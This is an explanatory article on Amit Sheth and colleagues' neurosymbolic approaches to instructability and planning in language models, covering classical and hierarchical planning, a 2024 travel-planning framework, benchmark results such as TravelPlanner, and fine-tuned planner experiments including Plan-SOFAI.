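# Amit Sheth on neurosymbolic methods for instructability and planning in generative AI

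## What instructability and planning mean, and who makes the argument

Instructability is how reliably an AI system carries out what a person tells it to do, including instructions with many steps. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a request for a procedure with a fluent list of steps. The computer scientist Amit Sheth argues that such lists often fail when someone follows them. A step may need something that no earlier step supplied, or the order may break a rule of the task. He proposes giving the system explicit knowledge of the task's steps, their order and the rules that govern them.

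Sheth made this case in 2024 with Vishal Pallagani and Kaushik Roy in *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI*, which dblp lists under the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. They proposed a three-part system built around a symbolic planner, drawing on two other pieces of work. In 2023, Pallagani and other researchers at the University of South Carolina and IBM, not including Sheth, ran experiments in which off-the-shelf language models planned poorly. *On the Prospects of Incorporating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Automated Planning* (2024), by Pallagani, Roy and colleagues, with Sheth as last author, reviewed 126 papers.

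Sheth is a professor at the University of South Carolina and was the founding director of its Artificial Intelligence Institute (AIISC) from July 2019 to September 2023. His earlier research included distributed workflows, according to AIISC's *Dr. Amit Sheth* page, so he studied explicit descriptions of work processes well before language models. Sheth and Biplav Srivastava supervise Pallagani's doctoral work, *Generalized Planning Using Language Models and its Applications* (2026), on whether language models can advance automated planning while keeping its guarantees. Roy was a doctoral student at AIISC and works on building knowledge of processes into learning systems. The University of Alabama's *New Fall 2025 Faculty* lists him as an assistant professor.

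### From instructable systems to instruction tuning

The term "instructability" predates generative AI. In 1988 Witten and MacDonald, at the University of Calgary, argued in *Autonomy, Intelligence, and Instructability* that for many jobs people will want a machine they can teach rather than a self-motivated one. In the 1990 report *Instructable Systems*, MacDonald pointed out that "instruct" means both to command and to teach, and called for machines that allow both. The intended user could do a task and show it to another person, but could not program. The system generalised from the user's examples, guided by the user's other instructions, which could drastically cut the number of examples it needed.

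Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, describe one such system, Instructo-Soar, which controlled a robot arm and learned from typed instructions while it worked. When the instructor told it to push the green button, a command it had not yet learned, it asked how. The instructor replied with smaller commands: move to the grey table, move above the green button, move down. The program could not carry out "move above the green button" either, so the instructor added that the arm should first go up. Instructo-Soar then stored the whole hierarchy as a new task. Instructors could break a task up in any way. Huffman calculated that they could teach a procedure of six basic actions through more than 100 different sequences of instructions, and one of seven through more than 400.

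Huffman and Laird separated this kind of learning from what they called the mapping problem, turning a sentence into the program's internal representation. Part of that problem is grounding, which means linking words such as "the green button" to real things, places, times and possible actions. They did not try to solve the mapping problem, and used fairly standard language processing that covered enough sentences for their demonstrations. Language models, by contrast, can process almost any phrasing but do not usually keep a stored task hierarchy that a person can inspect.

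The Calgary systems and Instructo-Soar, both early work on instructability, already combined learning with symbols. They produced explicit task descriptions, many of them by generalising from what a teacher showed or told them. Sheth, Pallagani and Roy therefore oversimplify the history when they describe early instructability as a matter of explicit rules and logic, with deterministic guarantees.

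Today developers mostly get language models to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and desired outputs. To see what it changes, it helps to start with the training that comes before it. A model of the GPT kind assigns a probability to a text *T* made of tokens (words or pieces of words) *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ by multiplying the probability of each token given all those before it:

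P(*T*) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that real text becomes more probable. Instruction tuning is a case of what Pallagani and colleagues define as fine-tuning. It starts from those parameters, θ, and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the error *L* on the new data *D*:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(θ, *D*)

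Here η sets the size of the step and ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest. After enough such steps, the model tends to answer an instruction instead of continuing the text with another instruction, as it might have before.

Sheth, Pallagani and Roy see a gap between this objective and the user's. Both stages of training reward a model for predicting words that somebody wrote, while the user wants the job done. For a short, familiar request, the two objectives mostly coincide. In a long procedure they can diverge, because leaving out one step barely changes how plausible the text looks but can ruin every later step.

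Language models may be able to plan despite the gap, since predicting text about tasks may require a model to learn a good deal about how tasks work. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) write in *Neurosymbolic AI* that GPT-4 may acquire the necessary knowledge from data alone, but they object that nobody can reliably check whether it has, because the knowledge is hidden in the network. Developers have also added reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its answer passes a test, which ties training more closely to results. Researchers therefore need to measure how often models fail at multi-step tasks, and they can use problems from automated planning, where a computer can check every answer.

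### What counts as a plan

A classical planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Pallagani and colleagues give the standard formal version. A state *s* is a set of facts that are currently true. Each action *a* has a cost, a set of preconditions pre(*a*), and two sets of effects: the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). If some precondition does not hold in *s*, the action has no result at all. If they all hold, the new state is

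*s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)

which is the old state plus the added facts and minus the deleted ones. A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which every action is allowed when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Some papers call this a satisficing plan. An optimal plan is a valid plan of the lowest possible cost.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for a planning competition. In PDDL, a domain defines the kinds of objects and actions that a family of problems shares, and each problem separately specifies its own start and goal. The most familiar domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a version with four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on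 it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x | all three preconditions |
| Put down x | hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | both preconditions |
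| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | all three preconditions |

Suppose block A sits on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. Four actions solve the problem.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A on B; B on the table; A clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack A from B | Hand holds A; B on the table; B clear |
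| 2 | Put down A | A and B on the table; both clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B; A on the table; A clear |
| 4 | Stack B on A | B on A; A on the table; B clear; hand empty |

A shorter answer is to unstack A from B, pick up B, and stack B on A. This plan is invalid because the hand still holds A after the first action, and picking up B requires an empty hand. The second action therefore produces no state for the third to start from. The answer still reads well, and a person following it would put A down without being told. The same restriction applies when the rules are stated in English, as they are in the prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a test of OpenAI's o1 model.

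### What a symbolic planner needs, and what it guarantees

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a plan using the explicit rules of the problem. With two blocks, the search is trivial because there are only five states, and they form a line: A on B, hand holding A, both on the table, hand holding B, B on A. The plan above goes from one end to the other, so no shorter plan exists. With ten blocks, there are nearly 59 million ways to arrange the blocks on the table, and planners use heuristics, which are estimates of the distance to the goal, to decide which states to explore first. A sound planner applies an action only where its preconditions hold, so every plan it returns is valid. A complete planner will also find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory, and an optimal planner returns the best plan by a chosen measure, such as the fewest actions. Many practical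 planners give up the guarantee of an optimal plan to run faster.

All of these guarantees are relative to the description the planner receives. If the domain file omits the rule that picking up a block requires an empty hand, the planner may return this plan as valid: unstack A from B, pick up B, put down A, stack B on A. A real robot could not carry it out, because its hand would have to hold both blocks after the second step. People normally have to write the domain file, deciding which facts matter and listing every precondition and effect, and Pallagani names such hand-engineered models as one reason classical planners transfer badly to new domains. Language models might take over some of the writing. *Text2World* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well they produce PDDL domains from descriptions in words, and *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*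 (2026) treats the same task as a search problem. The sample Blocksworld descriptions in both papers already name and explain the facts and actions, so whoever wrote them had done much of the modelling. A user who simply asks for a job to be done has not done that work.

A hierarchical task network (HTN) contains even more human knowledge. It stores the basic actions along with recipes that break a large task into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. For the blocks, a recipe for "put B on A" might be to clear B, clear A, and then move B onto A. In the recipe for clearing a block, the planner does nothing if the block is already clear. Otherwise, it clears whatever sits on the block, unstacks that block and puts it down. Expanding these recipes yields exactly the four actions in the table. An ordinary planner has to discover that A must move first, whereas here a person has written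 it down. That can save a great deal of search, but the planner cannot find a solution the recipes leave out. Huffman and Laird's instructor built up a similar hierarchy for the green button, one answer at a time.

### What "neurosymbolic" means

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which work on explicit facts and rules. In 2023, Sheth and colleagues based their case for this combination on the distinction between System 1 and System 2, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 turns raw sensation into recognisable things, and System 2 deliberates. Sheth and colleagues assign perception to neural networks, and reasoning and planning to symbolic knowledge. The analogy explains the design but cannot show that it is necessary, since a machine need not divide its work as a brain does. Their stronger argument is the practical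 one that if a system links its outputs to explicit knowledge, an auditor can trace a decision back to the guideline behind it, which matters in fields such as healthcare.

Sheth and colleagues sort the methods by the direction in which knowledge moves. "Lowering" compresses symbolic knowledge into a form that a network can use. The knowledge usually comes from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, which a program converts into lists of numbers. This scales to millions of entities, but it loses some of the relations' meaning and leaves users without explicit rules to read. "Lifting" maps patterns in the network onto symbols, so that symbolic reasoning can take over. In the looser form of lifting, a language model reads a request and passes parts of it to separate tools, such as a mathematics solver. A language model that writes PDDL for a symbolic planner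 fits this description. Sheth and colleagues rate this arrangement only "medium" for planning, because it depends on the language model understanding the request.

They give their highest ratings to systems whose neural and symbolic parts train together as one pipeline. The ratings are their own judgements, and the article supports them with one result. Experts were satisfied with 70% of a mental health assistant's responses when it used such a pipeline, against 47% for a looser arrangement with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The difference is sizeable, but the result concerns conversation quality in a single application and does not cover planning.

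Sheth and colleagues prefer knowledge graphs to formal logic for the symbolic half, mainly because graphs are easier to update. They also want to extend graphs beyond entities and relations, starting with workflows, constraints and process structures. Such process knowledge is explicit knowledge of how a task is done, in what order and under what rules. A clinical guideline, for example, can list which questions to ask a patient and which answers mean the patient needs help at once.

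## The 2024 proposal for making language models follow instructions

In *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI*, Sheth, Pallagani and Roy (2024) call instruction tuning a rebranded form of supervised fine-tuning, with the same weaknesses. Good examples are scarce because it is hard to write instructions varied enough to cover everything a model should do. A model improves mainly on tasks that are common in its training data and does badly on rare or new ones. It may also pick up the style and surface patterns of good answers without learning the task. The last two points come from 2023 papers, one of which concerns the narrower practice of training a model to imitate a proprietary one. Even if all these criticisms are right, whether an explicit planner would do better depends on how it works.

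### From a request to a booking

The proposed framework has three parts: a symbolic task planner, a neural semantic parser and a neurosymbolic executor. The running example is a request for a ten-day cultural tour of Japan that includes Tokyo, Kyoto and Nara during cherry blossom season.

The task planner is a hierarchical task network, so it works from stored recipes, whose content comes from a graph of process knowledge. One of the paper's graphs shows how a robotic gripper fetches an object, with each movement under the larger step it belongs to. In another example, process knowledge guides a health assistant's follow-up questions to keep them safe and medically accurate. For the tour, the planner produces three subtasks: choose dates within the season, identify cultural sites and events in the three cities, and outline each day to balance travel with visits.

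The semantic parser is a small language model, fine-tuned to turn each subtask into specific actions with places and times. From the subtask of identifying sites and events, it produces these actions, listed here in date order:

| Date | City | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Tokyo | Attend the cherry blossom festival in Ueno Park |
| 3 April, 10:00 | Tokyo | Book entry to the Tokyo Skytree |
| 4 April | Kyoto | Buy tickets for the Gion Matsuri parade |
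| 5 April, 13:00 | Kyoto | Visit Kinkaku-ji |
| 6 April, 15:00 | Nara | Join the deer feeding in Nara Park |

The 2024 proposal criticizes ordinary language models for writing coherent plans that fail in practice, but its own sample output contains such a plan. The plan includes watching the Gion Matsuri parade on 4 April, but Kyoto holds the festival in July, with the main processions of floats on 17 and 24 July.

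The error arises in the handoff between the first two parts. The HTN planner stops at three broad subtasks, well short of executable actions, and the neural parser chooses the events, dates and times by itself. The example shows no symbolic check between that choice and the booking.

The executor then carries out the actions and keeps an explicit record of the state. For the Skytree, it books through the online ticketing system, retrieves the confirmation and adds it to the itinerary. It then watches for schedule changes or bad weather and adjusts the plan. For the parade, it would presumably find no tickets on sale, perhaps after buying train tickets to fit the parade.

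### What a knowledge graph could check

Sheth, Pallagani and Roy propose using knowledge graphs for both grounding and alignment. In grounding, a graph supplies the real entities and their attributes. For example, "cherry blossom season" becomes late March to early April, and travel between cities becomes a seat on a bullet train. A regularly updated graph could also hold festival dates.

The paper does not spell out a check that would use those dates. The following one is an illustration and not part of the proposal. Let attend(*e*, *c*, *d*) be the action of attending event *e* in city *c* on date *d*. It has three preconditions:

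- the traveller is in *c* on *d*
- *e* takes place in *c*
- start(*e*) ≤ *d* ≤ end(*e*)

The graph would list the Gion Matsuri as running from 1 July to 31 July. Since 4 April falls before 1 July, the last precondition fails and the system cannot schedule the visit. Moving it to July would conflict with the user's request for cherry blossom season, so the planner has to replace the parade with another event.

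If the graph has no dates for the festival, the result depends on how the designers treat missing facts. In classical planning, a fact absent from the state counts as false. The system would then reject the parade, but also every genuine April event whose dates nobody had entered. If the designers let the system proceed when facts are unknown, it will accept the impossible booking.

The system could also ask the user for missing information. *Grounding From an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (Bajaj, Shalin and colleagues, 2024), which has Sheth as last author, describes a drone that surveys an area with a human operator. When the drone meets something it cannot identify, it asks the operator and updates its knowledge. A travel assistant could easily do the same, provided that someone had already written the date precondition. Otherwise, it would not check for a date.

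In the proposal, alignment means that outputs fit the user's intentions and ethical standards. The graph would store norms and preferences, which in the Japan example include accessible hotels, dietary needs and a budget. A budget is easy to convert into a precondition, but an ethical norm is much harder to express as entities and relations, and the paper gives no worked example of one.

Sheth, Pallagani and Roy write that their framework "delivers improved accuracy and consistency" on detailed instructions. They report no implementation or experiment, so the claim is a prediction.

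### Who writes the recipes

Medicine has published guidelines that someone can turn into a graph, but touring Japan has no equivalent, so a person would have to write a recipe for it and another for each new kind of request. The proposal assumes an extensive library of recipes but doesn't specify who would build it or what the system should do when no recipe fits. A standard HTN planner returns no plan in that case, whereas a language model at least attempts one. Bajaj and colleagues concede that symbolic systems are brittle and often fail to generalise, and look to neural methods for a remedy.

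Later research has moved some of this work to language models. *ChatHTN* (2025) interleaves symbolic HTN planning with approximate planning by a language model, which can help when the library lacks a recipe. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) covers learning recipes during use, and *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) covers using language models to write HTN descriptions. This saves human labour, but a recipe from a language model can contain the same kinds of mistake as a plan from one.

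In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) use the language model more safely, having it write only the heuristic that guides the search. The recipes come with the test domains. They tested heuristics from nine models in seven standard domains, against two general-purpose heuristics and an established HTN planner called PANDA. A bad heuristic can waste a great deal of time, but it cannot cause a sound planner to include an illegal step in a plan.

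### GPT-4's 0.6% on TravelPlanner

The proposal cites the 2023 planning experiments, but its most striking evidence is that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of requests in *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and a fixed database of nearly four million records on flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. Scripts check each plan against eight commonsense constraints, such as having somewhere to sleep and not repeating a restaurant. They also check the user's own requirements, which always include a budget and may include room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. The final pass rate counts only plans that satisfy every applicable constraint.

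When Xie and colleagues supplied the necessary data, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints on the 1,000 test tasks, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. If the constraints were independent, a model with that success rate would satisfy all eight about 18% of the time (0.806⁸ ≈ 0.18). Requiring all eight is strict but reasonable, because one missing hotel can ruin a trip. Some of the rules are more debatable, such as the one against repeating restaurants, since many travellers would gladly return to a good one. The benchmark also deliberately leaves the commonsense rules out of the request, but a developer who has read the scoring rules can program them in.

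The benchmark also has two settings. In the two-stage setting, where the model must find its information with search tools before it plans, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.6%. In the sole-planning setting, where the model receives the destination cities and the relevant data at the start, it scored 4.4%. Sheth, Pallagani and Roy quote only the 0.6%, which reflects failures of search as well as failures of planning. Some agents, for instance, kept searching with the wrong dates after getting no results. Hand-written rules did not help by themselves either, as a conventional greedy search that minimised cost scored zero.

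Systems with more structure now pass most of the tasks. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions. Each part has its own decision tree, with a language model making choices inside it, and a coordinator rejects combinations that break shared limits such as the budget. *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) first settles the order of cities and the days in each, then fills in transport, lodging, meals and activities. No later step may break a constraint that an earlier one has satisfied. The table gives final pass rates on the 180 validation tasks.

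| Setting | System | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| System finds the data | GPT-4-Turbo with search tools (Xie and colleagues) | 0.6% |
| System finds the data | llm-rwplanning, a language model with a constraint solver (rerun by Yuan and colleagues) | 85.0% |
| System finds the data | TriFlow with GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 91.1% |
| System finds the data | Behavior Forest (Yuan and colleagues) | 91.7% |
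| Data supplied | GPT-4-Turbo, prompted directly (Xie and colleagues) | 4.4% |
| Data supplied | Behavior Forest (Yuan and colleagues) | 94.4% |

Chen and colleagues compare TriFlow with the 4.4% baseline, but TriFlow retrieves its own data, so it should be compared with the 0.6% figure. They also list an earlier system, FormalVerify, which pairs a language model with formal verification tools and scores 93.3%, slightly higher than TriFlow. TriFlow is faster, taking 22.6 seconds per task compared with 245.7 for FormalVerify.

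### How much the explicit checks contribute

*IMAGINE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o on its own scored only 7%, even with the data supplied. TriFlow reached 91.1% with GPT-4o while finding its own data, so the added structure accounts for most of the difference. But that structure includes retrieval, a fixed order of decisions, validation and repair, and Chen and colleagues do not test these separately. The fixed order works much like an HTN recipe for trips, and the people who wrote it knew how the benchmark would score the plans.

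Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the checks in *State-Centric Decision Process*. Their agent writes down a condition that should hold after its next action, acts, and then compares the result with the condition. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the pass rate rose from 7.2% for ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and action, to 61.7%. Part of this gain came from the environment, which filtered out options that broke the budget or another constraint before the model chose a hotel or flight. When the researchers made every check pass automatically, their estimate of a separate TravelPlanner score fell from 96.7 to 75.0. On the four other benchmarks, removing the checks hurt performance more than removing any other part. The researchers attribute TravelPlanner's different result to the filter, which was already doing part of the checking.

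Training can also replace much of the structure. Zhang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that passed 5.9% of tasks with the data supplied. They generated 4,105 new travel requests and had larger models solve them, look for errors and correct the reasoning. They then fine-tuned the small model on this material and added reinforcement learning. Working alone, it passed 82.7%. This is evidence against the view that such training teaches only surface patterns. It fits well with the complaint about scarce examples, since TravelPlanner has just 45 training tasks and the researchers had to make thousands more. Whether the skill carries over to tasks other than travel is a separate question.

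Newer models also do better without any of this. Zhang and colleagues report 40% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, when it is given the data. *Mem2Evolve* (2026) reports 38.7% for GPT-5-Chat when prompted directly, but it labels the measure differently, so the two figures may not be comparable.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and separate benchmark, gave 15 models search tools and a travel-time calculator but no planner. The best model, GPT-5.6, fully solved 46.2% of the 533 feasible tasks. It invented no flights, hotels or other entities on 94.9% of tasks, so the non-existent flights that Sheth, Pallagani and Roy complained of had become rare. Its main weakness was handling needs that the traveller had not spelled out. If a request mentioned children or a disabled traveller, for example, the evaluator checked the booked hotels and attractions for particular facilities.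 GPT-5.6 fell short on 53.7% of the tasks with such needs.

The proposal's use of knowledge graphs in alignment could address this kind of failure. A graph could link each type of traveller to the facilities they require, much as the evaluator does. An agent given the evaluator's own list would probably score far higher, but that would amount to giving it the answers, and outside a benchmark someone has to decide what each traveller needs.

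### The language model moves to the front

Sheth and his collaborators soon changed the order of the parts. In the framework from *NeuroSymbolic Knowledge-Grounded Planning and Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Sheth, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025), the language model first drafts a complete plan in ordinary words. An interface converts the draft into structured actions and conditions and links them to a knowledge graph. Symbolic modules then check the plan for rule violations, safety problems, and scheduling or resource conflicts, and the plan goes through further rounds of revision.

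The proposal's example is a 16-year-old student who needs support under a multi-tiered system of supports, a school framework that gives students more intensive help as their needs grow. The plan must follow the protocol and stay within a budget. The system uses deduction to test the draft against the rules, and abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation or missing fact, to deal with gaps and conflicts. In a made-up case, suppose the protocol calls for weekly counselling but the budget covers only two sessions a month. Deduction would reveal the conflict, and abduction might then suggest that another programme pays for the remaining sessions, but that is a guess until somebody confirms it. If no such programme exists, a person has to decide whether to relax the protocol or exceed the budget.

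The new order changes what happens when knowledge is missing. In the 2024 design, a missing recipe can leave the user with no plan. In the 2025 design, the user still gets a plan when a rule is missing, but part of it goes unchecked. Many people would prefer a partly unchecked holiday plan to none, but for a student at risk, a partly unchecked plan could be more dangerous than no plan.

Vedant Khandelwal, a co-author of the 2025 article, has since proposed a general rule for where the symbolic part belongs. In a dissertation that Sheth advised, Khandelwal (2026) gives the symbolic part the job of fixing which options are allowed, and the neural part that of ranking them. The point at which to fix the options depends on how people or programs can check an answer:

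- In retrieval, relevance is a human judgement and no automatic check exists when the query arrives, so the system should limit the options at the input.
- In reasoning tasks where a check settles whether an answer is correct, the system can generate first and check afterwards.
- In planning, a check is just as cheap, but there are too few domains to train on. The symbolic structure should therefore come in before learning and again during generation, when an exact search keeps every step legal and the neural part ranks the choices.

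For planning, this resembles the 2024 design more than the 2025 one, which checks a plan after the language model has drafted it. The rule also lets one system treat different subproblems differently. In the Japan tour, a program can test whether an event falls on the chosen date, so the search should never offer the Gion Matsuri in April. No program can settle whether Kinkaku-ji or the Philosopher's Path would mean more to a particular visitor, so for that choice the symbolic part can at best supply a sensible list of places.

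## Experiments with language models as planners, alone and combined with a symbolic planner

The 2024 proposal rests partly on planning experiments from the year before, in which Sheth took no part. Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, tested five language models on classical planning problems. The eight researchers worked at AIISC, IBM and the Italian universities of Udine and Brescia. Their results help explain why the group paired language models with symbolic planners, but newer models have long since replaced all five, so the results don't show what current models can do.

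The same eight people had already turned a language model into a planner in *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022). They started from CodeT5, a small model trained on code in eight programming languages, because PDDL resembles code. They fine-tuned it for each of four domains on 14,400 solved problems. It then produced valid plans for 97% of new Towers of Hanoi problems and 90% of new Blocksworld problems with two to five blocks.

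For the 2023 study, they used six domains and graded their difficulty by the number of possible states and choices at each step. Ferry and Blocksworld counted as easy, Miconic (lifts and passengers) and Tower of Hanoi as medium, and Grippers (robots carrying balls between rooms) and Driverlog (drivers, trucks and packages) as hard. They generated 18,000 problems per domain, and Fast Downward, a widely used symbolic planner, supplied an optimal plan for each. They kept 3,600 of the problems in each domain for testing. The validator VAL checked every answer.

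| Model | Preparation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 (220 million parameters) | Fine-tuned | 97.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Codegen (350 million) | Fine-tuned | 38.0% | 23.7% | 9.8% |
| T5 (220 million) | Fine-tuned | 0.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| code-davinci-02 (OpenAI) | A few examples in the prompt | 23.5% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| code-davinci-02 | No examples | 17.4% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| text-davinci-03 (OpenAI) | A few examples in the prompt | 10.8% | 6.9% | 3.3% |

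The percentages are valid plans. Most of CodeT5's were also optimal: 86.2%, 90.4% and 66.7% of all its answers in the three classes.

Pallagani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works better than prompting, but they did not test the two methods under equal conditions. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on thousands of solved problems from the same domains as the test, with plans of similar length, while Code-davinci got only a few examples in its prompt and no change to its parameters. The two are also different models, and they were given the problems in different formats. Prompting and fine-tuning the same large model would have been a cleaner test. The table does show that a small model fine-tuned on particular domains can outperform a large general-purpose model in those domains.

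The comparison of T5 with CodeT5 is fairer because the two models have the same size and number of layers. T5 was trained on ordinary text and CodeT5 on both text and code, and only CodeT5 became a useful planner. Training on code was not enough by itself, though, since Codegen was also trained on code and did far worse than CodeT5. The researchers suspect this is because Codegen has no separate encoder, the part of a network that reads the input before another part writes the answer.

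### Longer plans, new names and unseen domains

High scores on familiar kinds of problems don't show how much a model has learned about planning. Pallagani and colleagues therefore tested the best fine-tuned model, CodeT5, and the best prompted one, code-davinci, on problems changed in three ways.

One change was to require plans of lengths outside the training range, with ten problems per difficulty class. CodeT5's plans achieved 46% of the goals on average, compared with 4% for Code-davinci's. Code-davinci produced a single valid plan, and neither model found an optimal plan.

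Another change was to rename the objects. This makes no difference to the problem, since a block called "b1" behaves like a block called "qzt". CodeT5's results nevertheless fell sharply:

| Object names | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| New letter-and-digit pairs | 66.0% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| Single digits | 47.1% | 42.7% | 39.6% |
| Three letters | 11.8% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
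| Any of these, with a lookup table | 97.5% | 92.5% | 89.1% |

With longer names, CodeT5 began to confuse objects with actions. The lookup table in the last row is ordinary code that replaces each unfamiliar name with one from the training data before the model reads the problem. A program can then restore the original names in the finished plan.

So CodeT5 had learned to solve these problems, but only in a particular vocabulary. A symbolic planner doesn't have this weakness because its rules apply to any object of the right kind, whatever its name. A very simple symbolic step enabled CodeT5 to handle unfamiliar names too, which thousands of training examples had not done. This supports the case for neurosymbolic methods only modestly, because the table turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one and adds no ability to plan. Training on more varied names might have worked as well, but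 the study didn't test this.

Code-davinci's scores are identical to two decimal places under every naming scheme, with and without the table. Separate runs of a model whose output is partly random would normally differ a little, so the exact match is hard to explain.

The hardest test used three new domains, Childsnack, Depots and Satellite, with ten problems each. Neither model produced a valid plan. The example in each prompt came from one of the six old domains, so it did not show code-davinci a solution from the new domain, but the model still chose relevant actions. CodeT5 mixed in names from its training, and in a published example from a logistics problem, its output included flying a truck.

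### A measure that penalises valid plans

Pallagani and colleagues also measured how far each plan strayed from Fast Downward's. For test problems *n* + 1 to *m*, they define the plan generalization error as

*E* = (1 / (*m* − *n*)) × Σ *H*(*y*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ) / |*A*|

Here *y*ᵢ is the optimal plan for problem *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's plan. *H* is the number of positions where the two plans have different actions, and |*A*| is the number of possible actions. An error of 0.5 or less counts as strong generalisation.

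But many planning problems have several equally good plans. Suppose a courier must deliver parcels P and Q in either order, and the only actions are "deliver P" and "deliver Q". Fast Downward happens to return the plan that delivers P first.

| Model's plan | Positions that differ | Error | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver P, deliver Q | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Deliver Q, deliver P | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Deliver P, deliver P | 1 | 0.5 | No |

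The reversed order is just as good as the reference plan, yet it gets the same error as that reported for the failures in unseen domains. Delivering P twice meets the threshold even though Q is never delivered. The validator's percentages are therefore much better evidence than the error scores.

### SOFAI: a fast solver, a slow planner and a controller

Since fine-tuned models were quick but unreliable, members of the same group also tried combining one with a symbolic planner. They used SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture based on Kahneman's two systems. A fast solver answers from past experience, a slow solver reasons from explicit rules, and a controller selects which answer to use. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023), which Sheth also did not co-author, introduced a version for planning called Plan-SOFAI. It used Plansformer as one of its fast solvers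 and Fast Downward as its slow solver.

With the default settings, and once the system has some experience of the domain, the controller works roughly as follows:

1. The fast solver proposes a plan with a confidence score. For Plansformer, the score comes from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in the plan.
2. The controller multiplies this score by *Q*, the average share of goals that the solver's earlier plans achieved. If the result is at least 0.6 and the new plan achieves at least half its goals, the system accepts the plan.
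3. Otherwise, the controller estimates how long the slow planner would take, using past problems of similar difficulty. If too little time remains, it tries to make do with the fast plan.
4. If there is time, the slow planner takes over whenever the fast plan achieves less than half its goals. For a better plan, the controller weighs the likely gain against the time.

In the last step, let *C* be the share of goals the fast plan achieves, *t* the slow planner's estimated time and *r* the time remaining. The controller calls the slow planner if

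1 − 0.4 × *t*/*r* > *C* × *Q*

Suppose the slow planner needs about 30 of the remaining 60 seconds, and earlier fast plans achieved 90% of their goals. The left side is then 0.8. A fast plan that achieves 70% of its goals scores 0.63, so the controller calls Fast Downward. A fast plan that achieves all of its goals scores 0.9, so the controller keeps it. At this stage, the system also has a 4% chance of trying the fast plan regardless, which lets it gain experience with fast plans.

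Fabiano and colleagues tested the system on 700 Blocksworld problems with up to 13 blocks and a 60-second limit per problem. Fast Downward alone solved 586, and adding Plansformer raised the count to 671, an increase of 14.5%, although the paper reports 19%. The average time also rose, from 12.3 to 18.7 seconds.

The gain depends on an unusually loose definition of "solved", which requires a plan to achieve only about half its goals. The published averages show how much this matters. With Plansformer, the average share of goals achieved over all 700 problems was 0.89, counting unsolved problems as zero. Let *f* be the number of plans that achieved every goal. The other 671 − *f* achieved at least half, so, allowing for rounding,

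*f* + 0.5 × (671 − *f*) ≤ 0.895 × 700

which gives *f* ≤ 582. Fast Downward alone completed 586. The combined system therefore found no more complete plans than the symbolic planner did, and its whole advantage consisted of partial ones.

As Fabiano and colleagues argue, a partial plan can be useful when the alternative is no plan. A user can also set the threshold to require every goal, but they give no results for that setting. Fast Downward also had a harder task, because it had to find the best possible plan. The comparison would have been fairer if it had only needed to find a valid one.

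A second test used 240 problems in which agents must reason about what other agents know. Here the fast solver looked up the most similar problem in memory and reused its plan, without a language model. The number of problems solved rose from 149 to 222, and the average time fell from 42.7 to 14.5 seconds. But a version that picked a stored plan at random still solved 181, so much of the gain came from the generous scoring and the chance to reuse old plans.

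Yan, Fabiano and Abate apply a stricter standard in the more recent *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026). They use SOFAI to steer robots, with a small neural network as the fast solver. Their controller accepts the network's path only if it reaches the goal without a collision.

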